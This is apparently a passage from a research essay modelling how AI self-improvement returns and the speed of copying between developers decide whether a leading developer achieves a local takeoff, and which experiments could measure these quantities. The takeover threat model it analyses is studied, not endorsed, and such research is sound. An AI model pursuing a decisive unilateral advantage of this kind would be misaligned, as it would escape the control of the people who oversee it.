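With r below 1, the rival closes most of the gap even if the leader shares nothing, because the leader's progress slows first. With r above 1, the gap widens unless improvements spread. At r = 3, the leader would reach physical limits before the rival began. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that high enough returns on self-improvement produce a local takeoff regardless of other conditions. It also shows that his argument depends heavily on those returns being high, and the published ranges for r include values close to every row of the table.

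The results also depend on how long the first doubling takes, which Eth and Davidson set at one month only as an example. If it took a year, a four-month delay would leave the rival behind by a factor of about 1.3 in the first three rows. But with a fast start, even a process that fizzles gives the leader a temporary eightfold advantage, and Yudkowsky could argue that a few months at that level would give the leader enough time to act.

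### What the experiments could supply

Scaffold experiments can measure some of the quantities in these models. Comparing the system with a fixed editor gives an estimate of k within that system, and repeating the comparison over several generations would show whether k rises or falls. The time per round gives the delay in the loop, and transfer tests give the upper limit on s for scaffold edits. Self-training experiments can show how much each additional unit of compute adds and how much of a skill passes to another model through distillation.

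None of this yields r for AI research as a whole. A rise from 60% to 80% on a benchmark can't be converted into a known number of doublings. The runs also last only hours or weeks, while r describes how much harder ideas become to find as a field uses them up. The companies hold the most useful missing numbers. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend to run AI for their own research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

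The speed of spread is even less well known. A measured lag reflects both copying and independent discovery, so s can't be determined from the lag alone. Nor does the lag show whether s would rise with growth. AI that speeds up a leader's research might equally speed up a follower's copying. In the two-developer example, a tenfold increase in growth raises the final ratio from 1.5 to 6 if the speed of copying doesn't change, but leaves it at 1.5 if copying also becomes ten times as fast. Researchers could test whether better AI speeds up copying by giving successive generations of agents the same incomplete description of a competitor's method and timing how long each takes to make it work on a different model.
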